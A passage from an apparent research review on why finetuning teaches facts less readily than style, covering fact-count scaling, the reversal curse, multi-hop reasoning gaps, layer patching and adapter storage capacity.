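Here A is accuracy, N is the number of facts, and c and a are constants for a given test. Under this law, each tenfold increase in the number of facts multiplies accuracy by the same fraction. In an invented example, if accuracy fell from 90% with 20 facts to 60% with 200, it would be 40% with 2,000 facts and about 35% with 4,000.

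The fall happened even though each fact still had 10,000 characters of training data, and even though Zhao and colleagues chose the training format most similar to each test. Learning many facts therefore seems to be harder than learning a few, even with the same amount of training data for each.

The direction of this trend is more certain than its shape. Three sizes are very few for identifying a power law, since many curves can pass close to three points. Training costs also limited the researchers to one run for each of the larger datasets, so an unlucky run could shift the curve noticeably. These runs all used Gemini 1.5 Pro and data about real entities.

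The larger datasets are also outside the study's intended range. According to its introduction, the study concerns finetuning on about 10,000 to 100,000 tokens, because much larger datasets amount to continued pretraining and may behave differently. At a typical four characters per token, a set of 20 facts is about 50,000 tokens, which is within that range. The set of 200 facts is about 500,000 tokens, and the set of 4,000 is about 10 million, or 100 times the upper limit. By that reasoning, the decline could partly reflect a change from finetuning to continued pretraining.

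LoRA might also have contributed, because it trains relatively few parameters. The facts themselves should fit easily, since four thousand three-digit numbers contain only about 40,000 bits, or 5 kilobytes. But training also pushes the model to predict all the other words in the 10 million tokens of text. Zhao and colleagues used LoRA because it is more stable than full finetuning, and did not repeat the large runs with full finetuning to see whether accuracy held up better.

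This result does the most to explain the poor score in the Wikipedia experiment, which used hundreds of facts. It also points to a difference between facts and styles, since more examples of one style reinforce each other, while adding more facts makes the model learn all of them less well.

### Personas and real entities

A tone belongs to the model or a character it plays, whereas news is about the outside world. If this difference mattered for learning, models should learn facts about a persona more easily than facts about a real company or species. Zhao and colleagues made this comparison, the one most relevant to style versus facts, and found that personas were not significantly easier in the runs with 20 facts. They call this surprising because the difference is central to how people usually distinguish task customisation from knowledge injection.

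The comparison is much less informative than it looks. The personas had only role-play training data, because the researchers thought no other format made sense for a character the model was supposed to become. A fair comparison therefore has to use the role-play data for real and fictional entities as well, but in that data the model plays those entities too. In one sample, a user asks a Dr Chamberlin how many students enrolled in a modal logic seminar in autumn 2001, and the model answers in character that there were 32. Teaching a model to be Dr Chamberlin is almost the same task as teaching it to be Leif the park ranger, so we should expect similar scores whether or not facts about the outside world are harder to learn.

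A stronger test would also have taught personas through articles, to see whether that format works as badly for a character as it does for a company. *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* shows that this is possible. It trained a version of Gemini 3 Flash on invented Reddit threads, blog posts, emails and research papers about a world in which Gemini has certain good traits. It also had chat examples in which the assistant displays those traits, so it had both formats that the grid would have needed for its personas.

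A deeper problem is that a fact about a persona is not a style. That Leif knows 750 miles of trails is an ordinary fact, and even the emotional facts only describe a manner. A model could correctly answer a direct question about Leif by saying, in a flat tone, that he is enthusiastic. In the tone experiment, by contrast, the judge saw how each model replied to remarks such as a user's opinion that pineapple belongs on pizza, so to pass, a model had to write in the tone rather than describe it.

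The NeurIPS version of the paper concludes that finetuning information about a real-world event is not fundamentally harder than finetuning "information about writing style". The quoted phrase is accurate, since the grid did test information about a manner of speaking. The grid did not test real-world events, as its facts were invented details about people, species and companies. But developers who say that style is easy to train mean that a model readily starts writing in the style, which the grid did not measure.

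Other work gives some reason to think that a model can learn to state something about a subject, or about itself, without learning to act on it. In *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning*, finetuning on liberal or conservative conversations changed a model's answers to political questions and also influenced its behaviour on a separate task about gender bias. Finetuning on documents about factory farming, the gig economy and medical overdiagnosis changed the sentiment of its answers on those subjects but not its behaviour on related tasks. The two kinds of training differed in both format and topic, so the result can't show which was responsible for the difference.

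The grid also does not vary how familiar the material is to the model. The researchers made up every numerical fact, so those about Leif were as new to the model as those about Gotthard Dietrich. The superficial alignment hypothesis suggests that styles are easy to train because the model already has them. Comparing new facts about a persona with new facts about a company will not show whether this is true.

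### Does explaining the gap make it unreal?

Suppose all the results hold, and format, amount, exactness and the choice of test together explain the whole gap between 96.3% and 11%. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the belief in a fundamental difference between teaching knowledge and teaching a style "lacks empirical backing". They argue that the gap comes from factors that only tend to accompany knowledge injection.

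Whether that means the gap isn't real depends on the factor. Smoking shortens lives largely by damaging the heart and lungs. If researchers compared smokers only with non-smokers whose hearts and lungs were equally damaged, much of the difference in lifespan would disappear, but it would be wrong to conclude that smoking is harmless. But if smokers also happened to live near busy roads, researchers would be right to remove the effect of traffic before attributing the difference in lifespan to smoking.

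The same facts can be taught in different training formats. Facts often come in articles, but a language model can turn a manual into questions and answers fairly cheaply. Format mattered in the news experiment by Raghavendra and colleagues, where the model learned far more from questions than from plain text. To the extent that poor results come from training on articles, they reflect how people have been teaching facts rather than a difficulty with facts themselves.

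The number of facts is part of what makes them harder to teach than a style. Someone who wants a model to know a manual needs it to learn thousands of separate facts, whereas a style is usually one thing. Facts are no harder than style once the amount is equal, but that doesn't make the whole manual any easier to teach. The need for exactness is also part of the difficulty, at least for prices, dates and dosages, which are useless if they are only roughly right.

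So the study supports a narrower claim than its most quotable line. The high scores with 20 facts are strong evidence that finetuning has no special difficulty with facts as such, and nothing in the results suggests otherwise. But most practical attempts to teach a model facts involve many facts that have to be exact, and the study identifies both number and exactness as sources of difficulty. For a developer deciding whether to finetune on a company's records, facts are therefore still harder to teach than a style or task.

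Zhao and colleagues also left open how much of the original difference each factor explains. Finding out would require turning the 259 Wikipedia articles into question-answer pairs, training on those, and seeing how far the score rises above 11%. Their grid suggests that it would rise a good deal but stay well below the score for tones, because the articles contain so many facts and so many of those are figures.

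Comparing style and facts after the same training at least removes differences in the training text. In *Exploring Fact Memorization and Style Imitation in LLMs Using QLoRA*, Vyborov, Osypenko and Sotnyk (2024) assessed both in the imitations produced by a model trained on interviews with people. But the amounts to be learned are still unequal, as they were in *Dissecting Learning and Forgetting in Language Model Finetuning*, because ordinary text has one style and many facts.

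In the tone experiment, each model had to learn only one tone. A better test would make style as hard to learn as facts by training a single model on 4,000 arbitrary rules, such as "be sarcastic with Anna Berg, formal with Tom Okafor, melancholic with Li Na", and checking whether it used the right tone with each person. If facts and styles are learned in the same way, accuracy should fall about as steeply as it did with 4,000 facts. It very likely would, since each rule ties a name to an arbitrary value, just as a fact about yellow cards does.

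That outcome would partly support Zhao and colleagues, because it would show that style is easy to learn only when there is a single style. It would also explain why the developers' rule of thumb works well, since almost everyone who wants to teach a model facts has thousands of them, while hardly anyone needs a model to learn 4,000 tones.

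## The view that new facts are stored but hard to use

A third view, unlike most of the arguments so far, distinguishes between reciting a fact and using it. It holds that finetuning writes new facts into the weights, and the model can repeat them when asked, but it often can't combine them with other things it knows. Some earlier results suggest this. Models in the grid study did poorly on reasoning problems, and the model that Raghavendra and colleagues trained on news events did much worse on multi-hop questions than on direct ones.

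### The reversal curse

A model trained on "A is B" generally doesn't learn that B is A. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) named this failure in *The Reversal Curse*. They finetuned GPT-3 models on facts about invented celebrities, each with a unique description. For 30 of the celebrities the description always came before the name, as in "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne", and for another 30 the name always came first. Each fact appeared in 30 paraphrases that kept the same order.

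The largest model, with 175 billion parameters, then faced prompts it had not seen in training:

| Order in training | Accuracy in the same order | Accuracy in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |

(The 50.0% is partly a matter of marking, since it is harder to match a whole description exactly than to match a name.)

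A model might have learned the reverse fact too weakly to state it. Berglund and colleagues checked this using the celebrities whose names had come before their descriptions in training. Given a description, the models assigned the correct name no higher probability than a random one. A larger dataset, other models and extra examples of facts in both orders made no difference. Yet models could easily reverse a fact when it was in the prompt.

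Next-token training explains much of this. Training on the sentence about Uriah Hawthorne makes the name more likely after the title. Because the name comes last, the model never has to predict the title from it, so the loss doesn't favour weight changes that would help with a question about what Hawthorne composed. An update could in principle store the link in both directions, but Berglund and colleagues call the actual update "myopic" because it depends only on the current prediction, not on what someone might ask later.

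If this explanation is right, changing the training objective should change the result, and it does. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) found that GLM, a model that learns partly by filling in blanks from the text on both sides, scored about 80% on a reversal task on which Llama scored 0%. *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues, 2024) reported that training on each text backwards as well as forwards, with names kept intact, also helps a great deal.

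The reversal curse also affects facts from pretraining. Berglund and colleagues found that GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but could name the celebrity when given the parent only 33% of the time. It named Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother, for example, but couldn't name her son.

The reversal curse is a doubtful example of knowledge that a model has but can't use, though people often cite it as one. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) found in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* that models learn to reverse a fact only if training makes them predict the entity that would otherwise come first. Their measurements suggest that even these models store the two directions as separate entries. If so, a model trained in only one direction has not stored the reverse fact.

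### The same facts in the prompt and in the weights

Models fail at reversals after finetuning but manage them when the facts are in the prompt, so they can do the logic. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) studied this contrast more systematically in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*. They gave Gemini 1.5 Flash the same information either through finetuning or in the prompt, then asked the same questions.

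The model answered reversal questions almost perfectly when its prompt contained the whole set of invented celebrities, but it scored close to zero after finetuning on that set. Guessing would have scored about 25%, since each question had four possible names. The finetuned model did worse because it always chose names that had appeared as answers during training, whatever the description. Its near-zero score therefore reflects this strong bias as well as missing knowledge.

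In-context learning had a smaller advantage on other material. For one dataset, Lampinen and colleagues built a hierarchy of 110 categories of animals and objects, replaced the important words with nonsense, and spread the facts over 2,200 short documents. Finetuned models did better than chance on reversals, perhaps because related statements in the documents gave them another way to reach the answer. In-context learning was still better overall, but neither method did well when the documents contained only one fact about a category and the model had to infer the rest.

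They also found a fairly simple remedy. They had a language model read the training data in its prompt and write out rephrasings, reversals and other inferences, then added these to the finetuning set. The finetuned model often did better than the model that had the original data in its prompt. This is useful for developers, but it doesn't show that the finetuned model can now work out implications itself, because in many cases it may have trained on the conclusions.

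The difficulty may extend to procedures as well as facts. In preliminary experiments with an invented mathematical procedure, in-context learning again did better than finetuning, especially with few examples. All of these results come from one model, and much of the material was nonsense, which may have affected the two methods differently.

### When a finetuned fact reaches its implications

Unlike a reversal, which rearranges one fact, a multi-hop question combines several. *Hopping Too Late* (2024) uses the example "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". To complete it, a model has to identify the performer as John Lennon (the bridge entity) and then his spouse as Yoko Ono. If it must answer immediately, it has to do both steps internally.

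Finetuned models can sometimes draw inferences from new facts. Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024) trained the open model OLMo-7b on statements such as "John Doe lives in Tokyo", and it could then infer that people in John Doe's city speak Japanese. *Extractive Structures Learned in Pretraining Enable Generalization on Finetuned Facts* explains this by dividing the model's components into three groups. Informative components store the new fact as weight changes. Upstream components process the question and send the informative components the right query, "John Doe". Downstream components convert the result, "Tokyo", into "Japanese". Finetuning only has to supply the stored fact, because the model acquired the upstream and downstream components in pretraining.

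Where the model stores the fact matters. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, each working on the output of the one before. Feng and colleagues froze some layers during finetuning, then ranked the possible answers by the probability the model gave them. A score of 0 means the correct answer always came first.

| Layers frozen | New fact needed for the first step | New fact needed for the second step |
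|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00 | 1.80 |
| First 24 | 6.50 | 0.50 |
| Last 8 | 0.10 | 6.60 |
| All (no finetuning) | 9.25 | 9.50 |

A fact stored only in the late layers is of little use for the first step, because the model retrieves it too late to build on it. For the second step, the model gets little use from a fact stored only in the early layers, since it has already passed them when it finds the bridge. The model still recalled the trained facts perfectly in every run with some layers unfrozen, so perfect recall is weak evidence that a model can use a fact. *Dynamic Weight Grafting* also identified two routes by which models retrieve finetuned facts, one at the tokens that name an entity and one at the last token before the answer.

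Feng and colleagues suggest that a model learns to use facts when it is trained on the implications of facts it has already stored. They tested this with invented relations, in which "John Doe dax Tokyo" implied "John Doe wug the tiger" because they had assigned the tiger to Tokyo. Models trained on the facts before the implications, or on both mixed together, could later make the same kind of inference about new people. Models trained on all the implications before the facts learned every training statement but were much worse at these inferences. They had no stored facts from which to derive the implications, so they could only memorise them.

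These results are encouraging, but ranking a list of options is easier than producing an answer, and the effect appeared only at certain learning rates. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) ran a harder test in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*. They finetuned four models, including GPT-4o, on separate facts about fictional characters, such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing". The models learned the individual facts perfectly, but when they had to answer immediately where Russ's spouse was born, they did no better than chance. This happened even though the training data included worked examples of such questions about 450 other sets of characters.

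The results improved when the model had to learn only one of the two facts. Balesni and colleagues taught Llama 3 8B the favourite programming languages of fictional people, along with similar facts, then asked about real properties of each person's favourite language. Without visible reasoning, it answered about 20% of these questions correctly, compared with about 65% when the questions named the language. Models also did better than chance when the two facts appeared in the same training document. So models can connect finetuned facts to the rest of their knowledge, but only weakly.

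### The knowing–using gap

Dai and colleagues give the fullest statement of the third view. They call the difference between reciting a trained fact and reasoning with it the knowing–using gap, and they measure it in two ways:

Accuracy gap = A(recite) − A(use)

Time lag = T(use) − T(recite)

A(recite) is the model's accuracy, at the end of training, on the questions it trained on, and A(use) is its accuracy on new questions that require reasoning with the same facts. T(recite) is the epoch at which the model has learned the facts. T(use) is the first of ten consecutive epochs in which it answers the reasoning question correctly, with one test per epoch.

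The facts came from a biomedical and an academic database. Before training, the base models could answer at most 6% of the questions about them. One training question asked which gene or protein is expressed in an embryo (IGFBP3), and another asked which drug targets IGFBP3 (Mecasermin). The corresponding test question, called a chaining question, asked which drug targets the genes or proteins expressed in an embryo.

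Six Qwen and LLaMA models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, were each trained on 1,000 facts from each database. They recited 97% to nearly 100% of the facts but answered only 5% to 18% of the chaining questions. Larger models did not do consistently better. One model was also trained on datasets of 10 to 10,000 facts and recited at least 98% of the facts from each.

Some of the gap may come from questions that have more than one correct answer. Many genes are expressed in an embryo, so a model could name a drug that fits the question but isn't in the answer key. This is unlikely to explain most of the gap, because Balesni and colleagues also found a large gap with invented characters who each had only one spouse and one birthplace.

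The gap almost disappeared on intersection questions, such as which protein carries two named drugs, where the models answered 77% to 98% correctly. But the answer to that example, ALB, was also the answer to the training question about each drug, so a model could get it right by recalling the answer for one drug and ignoring the other. The models did badly on questions where they had to use a learned answer to find something else.

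To measure the time lag, Dai and colleagues trained models on only the facts behind a single question. With LoRA, the models could recite the facts after about 10 or 11 epochs. The runs that learned to answer the chaining question reliably typically took 15 to 17 epochs to do so. After 30 epochs, the models answered only about a third of the chaining questions. Full finetuning raised this to about 60% for the two Qwen models, but made little difference for the LLaMA models. The average lag is only approximate because the recitation time is averaged over all runs, while the chaining time is averaged over only the successful ones, which may also have learned the facts faster.

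### Self-patching

Dai and colleagues then looked for the missing knowledge inside the model. At every layer, a model has a representation of each token, which is a long list of numbers. Their method, self-patching, copies a representation from one layer to another:

1. Give the finetuned model a chaining question and save its representation of the entity named in the question, such as "embryo", at one layer.
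2. Run the same question again, and at a different layer replace the representation of "embryo" with the saved one.
3. Let the remaining layers run as usual and check whether the model now gives the right answer.
4. Repeat this for every pair of layers.

The copied numbers come from the same model processing the same question, so they add no outside information. If the answer changes from wrong to right, the model probably had the relevant information but in the wrong place.

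| Result across the six models | Biomedical facts | Academic facts |
|---|---|---|
| Trained facts recited | 98.6–99.8% | 97.4–99.1% |
| Chaining, before patching | 7.8–18.2% | 4.6–8.2% |
| Chaining, after patching | 31.6–54.2% | 18.2–31.0% |
| Intersection, before patching | 77.4–87.4% | 92.8–98.2% |
| Intersection, after patching | 92.1–98.7% | 99.4–100% |

For each model and database, patching raised chaining accuracy by a factor of 2.2 to 6.2. Copying representations from early or late layers into the middle ones helped most. Dai and colleagues conclude that finetuning often stores a fact where the model can easily recite it but not where the model does its reasoning.

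The timing fits this account. Among the runs that eventually learned to answer the chaining question, patching already produced the right answer in 73% of LLaMA 8B runs and 63% of Qwen 7B runs when the model had just learned the facts. Without patching, the figures were 12% and 5%. As training continued, patching worked between more pairs of layers, until the model no longer needed it. In other runs, this spread stopped before the model could answer without the patch. Once a model gives the trained answer a probability close to 1, the loss is almost zero, so further training barely changes the weights.

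However, the patched scores are an upper bound that a user could not obtain without the answer key. Dai and colleagues counted a question as a success if any pair of layers gave the right answer. A model with 28 layers has 784 such pairs, so some successes may be luck. To test this, they copied in the representation of an unrelated entity. That raised the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's score from 12.4% to 19.4%, compared with 50.4% for the correct entity. But they seem to have copied only between matching layers in this test, which gave 28 chances per question instead of 784, so it probably understates the role of luck.

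Better evidence comes from taking the representation of "embryo" from the training question and inserting it into the chaining question. Much the same pairs of layers worked as before (the correlation was 0.80), which would be unlikely if patching were only a random disturbance. Patching probably does recover real knowledge, though the headline figures may overstate how much. Even with the best pair of layers chosen for each question, patching left about half or more of the chaining questions unanswered.

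### From diagnosis to remedy

If the problem is that facts end up in the wrong layers, training should be able to move them. Dai and colleagues tried this with layer-wise representation self-distillation (LRSD), which adds a term to the usual loss:

L = L(answer) + λ × D

D is the distance between the entity's representation halfway through the model and its representation three-quarters of the way through, and λ sets the weight of this distance. Training pulls the earlier representation towards the later one. The method uses only the original questions and doesn't require patching the model afterwards.

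LRSD raised chaining accuracy from 8.5% to 16.6% and from 9.6% to 18.7% on two Qwen models, but only from 8.9% to 10.6% and from 13.2% to 15.7% on two LLaMA models. Chaining improved in all 12 paired runs, and recitation stayed around 98%. These results support the diagnosis, but even the best of these models still failed more than four out of five chaining questions.

Shi (2026) disputes part of the diagnosis in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*. Suppose finetuning teaches a model that a person is now a citizen of Japan. According to Shi, the model learns to output the word "Japan". To name the head of state of that person's country, it needs an internal representation of Japan as a country, and finetuning doesn't produce one where the next step would use it. In 25% to 56% of their errors, models finetuned in the usual ways gave the intermediate answer (here, "Japan") instead of the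 final one.

Shi's remedy, LEGIBLE, trains the model to represent "the country of citizenship of" this person the way it normally represents "Japan". On 213 questions of this kind, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 71%, compared with 30% after plain finetuning. LRSD scored 23%, and it also did no better than plain finetuning on the other two models tested. This suggests that moving representations between layers is not a general solution, but it doesn't refute the results of Dai and colleagues, because Shi used larger models and changed one fact at a time, whereas they added a thousand. LEGIBLE needs a bridge that the model already knows, such as Japan, so it would not obviously help with a newly invented product or protein.

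Unlike Dai and colleagues, Shi also reports how the same Qwen model did before any finetuning, when it answered only 54% of the equivalent questions about facts from its pretraining. Part of the knowing–using gap is therefore a general weakness of language models, known as the compositionality gap (*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, 2026). Plain finetuning makes it worse, cutting the score to 30%.

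Facts from pretraining also differ in how well a model can use them. *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It* (2026) distinguishes active facts, which a model can build on, from inert ones, which it can only recall. One test is whether a model that has learned to pair Paris with "crab" also answers "crab" for Munich. How simply a fact could be read from the model's representations before finetuning predicted success better than whether the model could recall it.

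### Does step-by-step reasoning close the gap?

All the multi-hop failures above occurred when models had to answer immediately. A model that reasons in writing can first write that Russ is married to Hay and then write where Hay was born. The bridge is then part of the text, so each step is a question much like those in the training data.

Balesni and colleagues found that the same models that did no better than chance without visible reasoning answered most of the questions correctly with it. Dai and colleagues found a smaller benefit. When they prompted for two reasoning steps, chaining accuracy rose from 12.4% to 39.0% on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, but only from 7.8% to 13.2% on the 1.5-billion-parameter one.

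Training probably accounts for much of this difference. Balesni and colleagues included examples of step-by-step answers in the finetuning data, whereas Dai and colleagues trained only on short answers and then asked for reasoning. The models Dai and colleagues trained also seem to have struggled with the requested format. When asked for reasoning, their accuracy on intersection questions fell from nearly 80% to between 24% and 40%, and any response without the label "Answer:" counted as wrong. The low scores therefore don't show that models can't use finetuned facts in visible reasoning.

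Reasoning also helps models recall facts from pretraining. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) tested 13 models on facts from Wikipedia and found that thinking before answering recovered 40% to 65% of the facts a model had stored but couldn't state directly. Reverse questions were among the types that improved most. To answer one, a model might think of several actors and check who their mothers are, which uses the direction it has learned.

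Many current models reason before they answer, so the gap is probably smaller in everyday use than in these experiments. But reasoning helps only if the model recalls the relevant fact. A chaining question names the entity to start from, but a user who asks for a travel plan may not mention that an airline has changed its baggage rules. A model finetuned on the new rules could then reason at length without recalling them.

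## How much of the information is new to the model

The superficial alignment hypothesis implies that a style is easy to train because the model already has it, so finetuning has little information to add. The model doesn't already have new facts. If that is the only difference, facts should be harder to train only to the extent that they contain more new information, which researchers can measure in bits.

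### Counting the bits

If a model gives the right answer a probability of p before training, learning that answer takes −log₂ p bits. The figures used earlier come from this formula. Learning which of ten equally likely tones to use takes about 3.3 bits, and learning a number between 1 and 1,000 takes about 10 bits. Learning 4,000 such numbers, if they are unrelated, takes about 40,000 bits, or 5 kilobytes.

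The information in other kinds of fact can be counted too. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, generated biographies of invented people by picking each detail at random. Each birth date was one of 67,200 possibilities, so it carries about 16 bits. The birth city, university, degree subject and employer add between 6.6 and 8.2 bits each, bringing the total to about 47 bits. The city where the person works adds no information, because it is always the city of the employer's headquarters.

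By this count, one short biography contains about 14 times as much information as a tone. But the 3.3 bits only identify which tone to use. They would be useless to a model that had never read anything sarcastic, and describing sarcasm from scratch would take far more. In contrast, specifying how many yellow cards an invented referee has shown takes about 10 bits whatever the model has read. The superficial alignment hypothesis is therefore right about a single style, which requires little new information because pretraining has already supplied nearly all of it.

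### Do the weights have room?

If facts take up more space than styles, a model might fail to learn them because it runs out of capacity. Allen-Zhu and Li measured this capacity by training models from scratch only on synthetic biographies. The models stored about 2 bits of fact per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training. At that rate, a model with 7 billion parameters could hold 14 billion bits, which by their estimate is more than the knowledge in English Wikipedia and all English textbooks.

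Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, used random tokens instead. Random text has no patterns to learn, so a trained model that predicts it better than chance must have memorised some of it. Their models held about 3.6 bits per parameter. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) combines the two results into a range of 2 to 4 bits per parameter.

LoRA trains far fewer parameters, so it can store far less new information. Thinking Machines calculated that the smallest possible adapter, of rank 1, has about 3 million parameters on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (Tan, Du and Feng, 2026) repeated the random-token test on adapters. They stored 2.0 to 3.4 bits per trained parameter on a very small model, and 2.0 to 2.5 on Qwen models of up to 1.5 billion parameters. These figures were still rising when training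 stopped, so the true limits are somewhat higher.

The table compares these capacities, at 2 bits per parameter, with what a developer might want to store.

| Item | Bits | Size on disk |
|---|---|---|
| One tone out of ten | 3.3 | Under 1 byte |
| 20 numbers from 1 to 1,000 | 200 | 25 bytes |
| 4,000 numbers from 1 to 1,000 | 40,000 | 5 kilobytes |
| Room in a rank-1 adapter, 8-billion-parameter model | 6 million | 750 kilobytes |
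| Room in a rank-16 adapter, 7-billion-parameter model | 80 million | 10 megabytes |
| Room in all the weights of a 7-billion-parameter model | 14 billion | 1.75 gigabytes |

Even the rank-1 adapter has 150 times the capacity needed to store 4,000 numbers, so a lack of capacity can't explain why models get some figures wrong when they have only 20 to learn.

Limited adapter capacity is a slightly more plausible explanation for the fall in accuracy between 20 and 4,000 facts, because the largest datasets in the grid also contained roughly 10 million tokens of text. Thinking Machines estimates that memorising such text takes about 1 bit per token, or about 10 million bits for these datasets. That exceeds the capacity of the rank-1 adapter in the table but would fill only an eighth of the rank-16 adapter. The model also needs less capacity than this, because it can learn the facts without memorising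 the sentences.

How much an adapter can store depends partly on where a developer puts it. Tan and colleagues found that adapters on a model's MLP layers, which process each token separately, stored 1.5 times as much as equally large adapters on its attention layers, which combine information across tokens. On a Qwen model, they stored more than four times as much. Thinking Machines also found that adapting only attention gave worse results. Following the original LoRA advice to adapt only attention could make facts harder to store than necessary, but the adapter would still have far more capacity than a few thousand facts require.

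### Room to store a fact is not enough to learn it

Thinking Machines points out that a network absorbs 2 bits per parameter after very long training. That figure doesn't measure how fast the network learns. When Allen-Zhu and Li showed their models each fact 100 times instead of 1,000, the models stored half as much.

Surrounding text made facts much harder to learn. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed the useful biographies with seven times as much junk, models given 100 exposures per fact stored about a twentieth as much useful knowledge as they did without the junk. With 1,000 exposures, the loss was only a factor of 1.3. Putting a special token in front of every useful passage reduced the twentyfold loss to a twofold one. In the Wikipedia experiment, the model had about 40 exposures to a fact stated once, and nothing in the articles marked which facts would be tested. Allen-Zhu and Li's numbers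 don't apply directly to finetuning, because they filled small models close to their limit, whereas a finetuned model has plenty of space left.

Tan and colleagues provide a closer comparison by finetuning a small Qwen model to look up details in invented personnel records included in the prompt. They planted 36 secrets among the examples, each an eight-digit number that appeared only as the answer to a question about a particular user. The model needed repetition to learn the numbers, even though they contain about 950 bits in total and the adapter could store more than four million.

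| Appearances in the training data | Times seen over three passes | Bits stored, out of 26.4 | Rough chance of producing the whole number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 4.5 | 1 in 4 million |
| 4 | 12 | 18.9 | 1 in 180 |
| 16 | 48 | 23.8 | 1 in 6 |

(The last column is calculated from the average number of bits still missing. If k bits are missing, the model gives the right number a probability of 2⁻ᵏ.)

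After four appearances, the model had stored 72% of the information in a secret, but it would almost always have failed a closed-book test on it. Missing the same share matters much less when the answer is shorter. A model missing 28% of the information in a tone would still pick the right one about half the time, and for a number between 1 and 1,000 it would be right about 1 time in 7. So even if training stored the same share of everything, tones would look easy in tests, three-digit figures hard, and long reference numbers nearly impossible.

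*Rote Learning Considered Useful* (2025) gives another reason to think that learning is the bottleneck. The method first links each subject to its answer through a meaningless token, the same one for every fact. It then trains the model on a few of those facts in ordinary wording, after which the model can answer ordinary questions about the rest. This took less data and computing than normal supervised finetuning, whose prompts were typically 20 times as long. The facts contained the same number of bits either way, so the saving came from making them easier to learn.

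### A method that can only strengthen what is there

The idea that finetuning merely brings out what a model already has is roughly true of reinforcement learning, in which a model writes its own answers and receives a reward for good ones. Tan and colleagues compared reinforcement learning with supervised finetuning, using the same adapter for both. On three-digit addition, where the base model was already right 77% of the time, both methods reached about 94% or more.

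In a test with planted secrets, supervised finetuning stored 92% of the bits in a set of two-digit codes, while reinforcement learning stored none. During reinforcement learning, the model made 1,536 attempts at a code that appeared 64 times in the training data, and at most ten were correct. It never produced a correct eight-digit number, so it never received a reward for one.

Reinforcement learning with simple rewards mostly can't teach a model information that is new to it. Supervised finetuning avoids this problem because the training data contains the answer. Developers coined the slogan that finetuning is for form and not facts to describe supervised finetuning, but it would be close to correct for reinforcement learning with simple rewards.

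### Measuring how much of a task is new

A tone is a choice from a short list, but nobody can list the ways of solving a school mathematics problem. To measure a task like that, Vergara-Browne and colleagues define its complexity as the length of the shortest computer program that does it well enough. For a task T and a target score δ:

C(T) = the length in bits of the shortest program that scores at least δ on T

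C(T | model) = the length of the shortest such program when it can also use the weights of a given pretrained model

The difference, C(T) − C(T | model), is the amount of information about the task that the model already contains.

For school mathematics, C(T) is presumably enormous, because the program would have to read English, plan a solution and calculate. A program that can call a pretrained model can be very short. For a list of 4,000 random numbers, the model doesn't help. With or without it, the program needs about 40,000 bits plus a little code to look up the right entry. We can therefore define exactly how new information is to the model by the extent to which having the model doesn't shorten the program.

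Nobody can calculate the shortest possible program, so Vergara-Browne and colleagues built short ones and measured their length and score. They used three methods:

- **A prompt.** The program contains a compressed prompt with a few worked examples, and sometimes an explanation of the task. It unpacks the prompt and puts it in front of each question.
- **Training data.** The program contains a compressed piece of a training set. It unpacks the examples, finetunes the model on them and then answers the questions.
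- **An adapter.** The program contains the numbers in a finished LoRA adapter and adds them to the model.

The prompts and training examples shrink a great deal because the pretrained model compresses them, using short codes for text it predicts well. An example with little that is new to the model therefore takes up little space. Prompts gave the best scores among the shortest programs, training data among medium-length ones, and adapters among the longest.

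Some programs were remarkably short. A 32-billion-parameter model called Olmo3 reached 72.2% on a test of school mathematics with a program of 4,358 bits, about 545 bytes. None of the three models tested had scored above 29.6% without help. A 7-billion-parameter version raised its score for translating English into French from 22.6 to 34.4 with a program of about 500 bytes. (The score, BLEU, measures overlap with a reference translation on a scale of 0 to 100.)

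Higher scores require larger programs. To reach 78.4% in mathematics, the larger Olmo3 model needed a program of about 1.2 million bits (151 kilobytes), 30 times the size of the 4,000 numbers. The 72.2% program is the size of only about 436 such numbers. Whether a task takes more bits than a set of facts therefore depends on the score the developer wants. If a large amount of new information were enough to make something hard to train, reaching 78.4% in school mathematics would be much harder than memorising the 4,000 numbers.

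The 151 kilobytes for the mathematics task are an upper bound, since a much shorter program might do as well. But the 5 kilobytes for the facts can hardly shrink, because random numbers don't compress. These experiments therefore can't rule out that the true complexity of the mathematics task is lower than that of the facts.

### The same data can be new to one model and familiar to another

Further training can reduce the amount of new information a model needs for a task. Before post-training, the 3-billion-parameter model SmolLM3 needed a program of about 6.2 gigabytes to reach its best mathematics score. After post-training, making the program longer than about a kilobyte had little effect on the score. Some of this drop is unsurprising, because the post-training data included the test's training set.

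In *The Behavioral Rate of Fine-Tuning*, David, Caillon and Allauzen (2026) finetuned models with LoRA, then compressed the adapters to find the smallest file that kept 90% of the improvement. For a mathematics dataset, this file took 0.41 bits for each number in the original adapter with Qwen2.5-7B, and 1.03 bits with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a related model that specialises in mathematics.

Perhaps the specialist needed more because it had already learned the easy parts, so that what it still gained from the data was harder to compress, but David and colleagues didn't establish the reason. The ranking of the datasets also differed between models. Labelling items in financial reports took the fewest bits of the three datasets for six of the seven models, but mathematics took fewer for the seventh.

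A better compression method could change these figures, and they measure only what it takes to keep an improvement that training has already produced. Still, they suggest that how much information a dataset contains depends on which model will learn it. Advice about whether a set of facts or a task is suitable for finetuning also depends on the model.

### Information that carries over

If a task can require more bits than thousands of facts and a model can still learn it well through finetuning, something other than the number of bits must matter. The obvious candidate is the reinforcement described earlier, in which learning from one example helps the model learn from the next.

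Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose a measure of this, excess description length (EDL):

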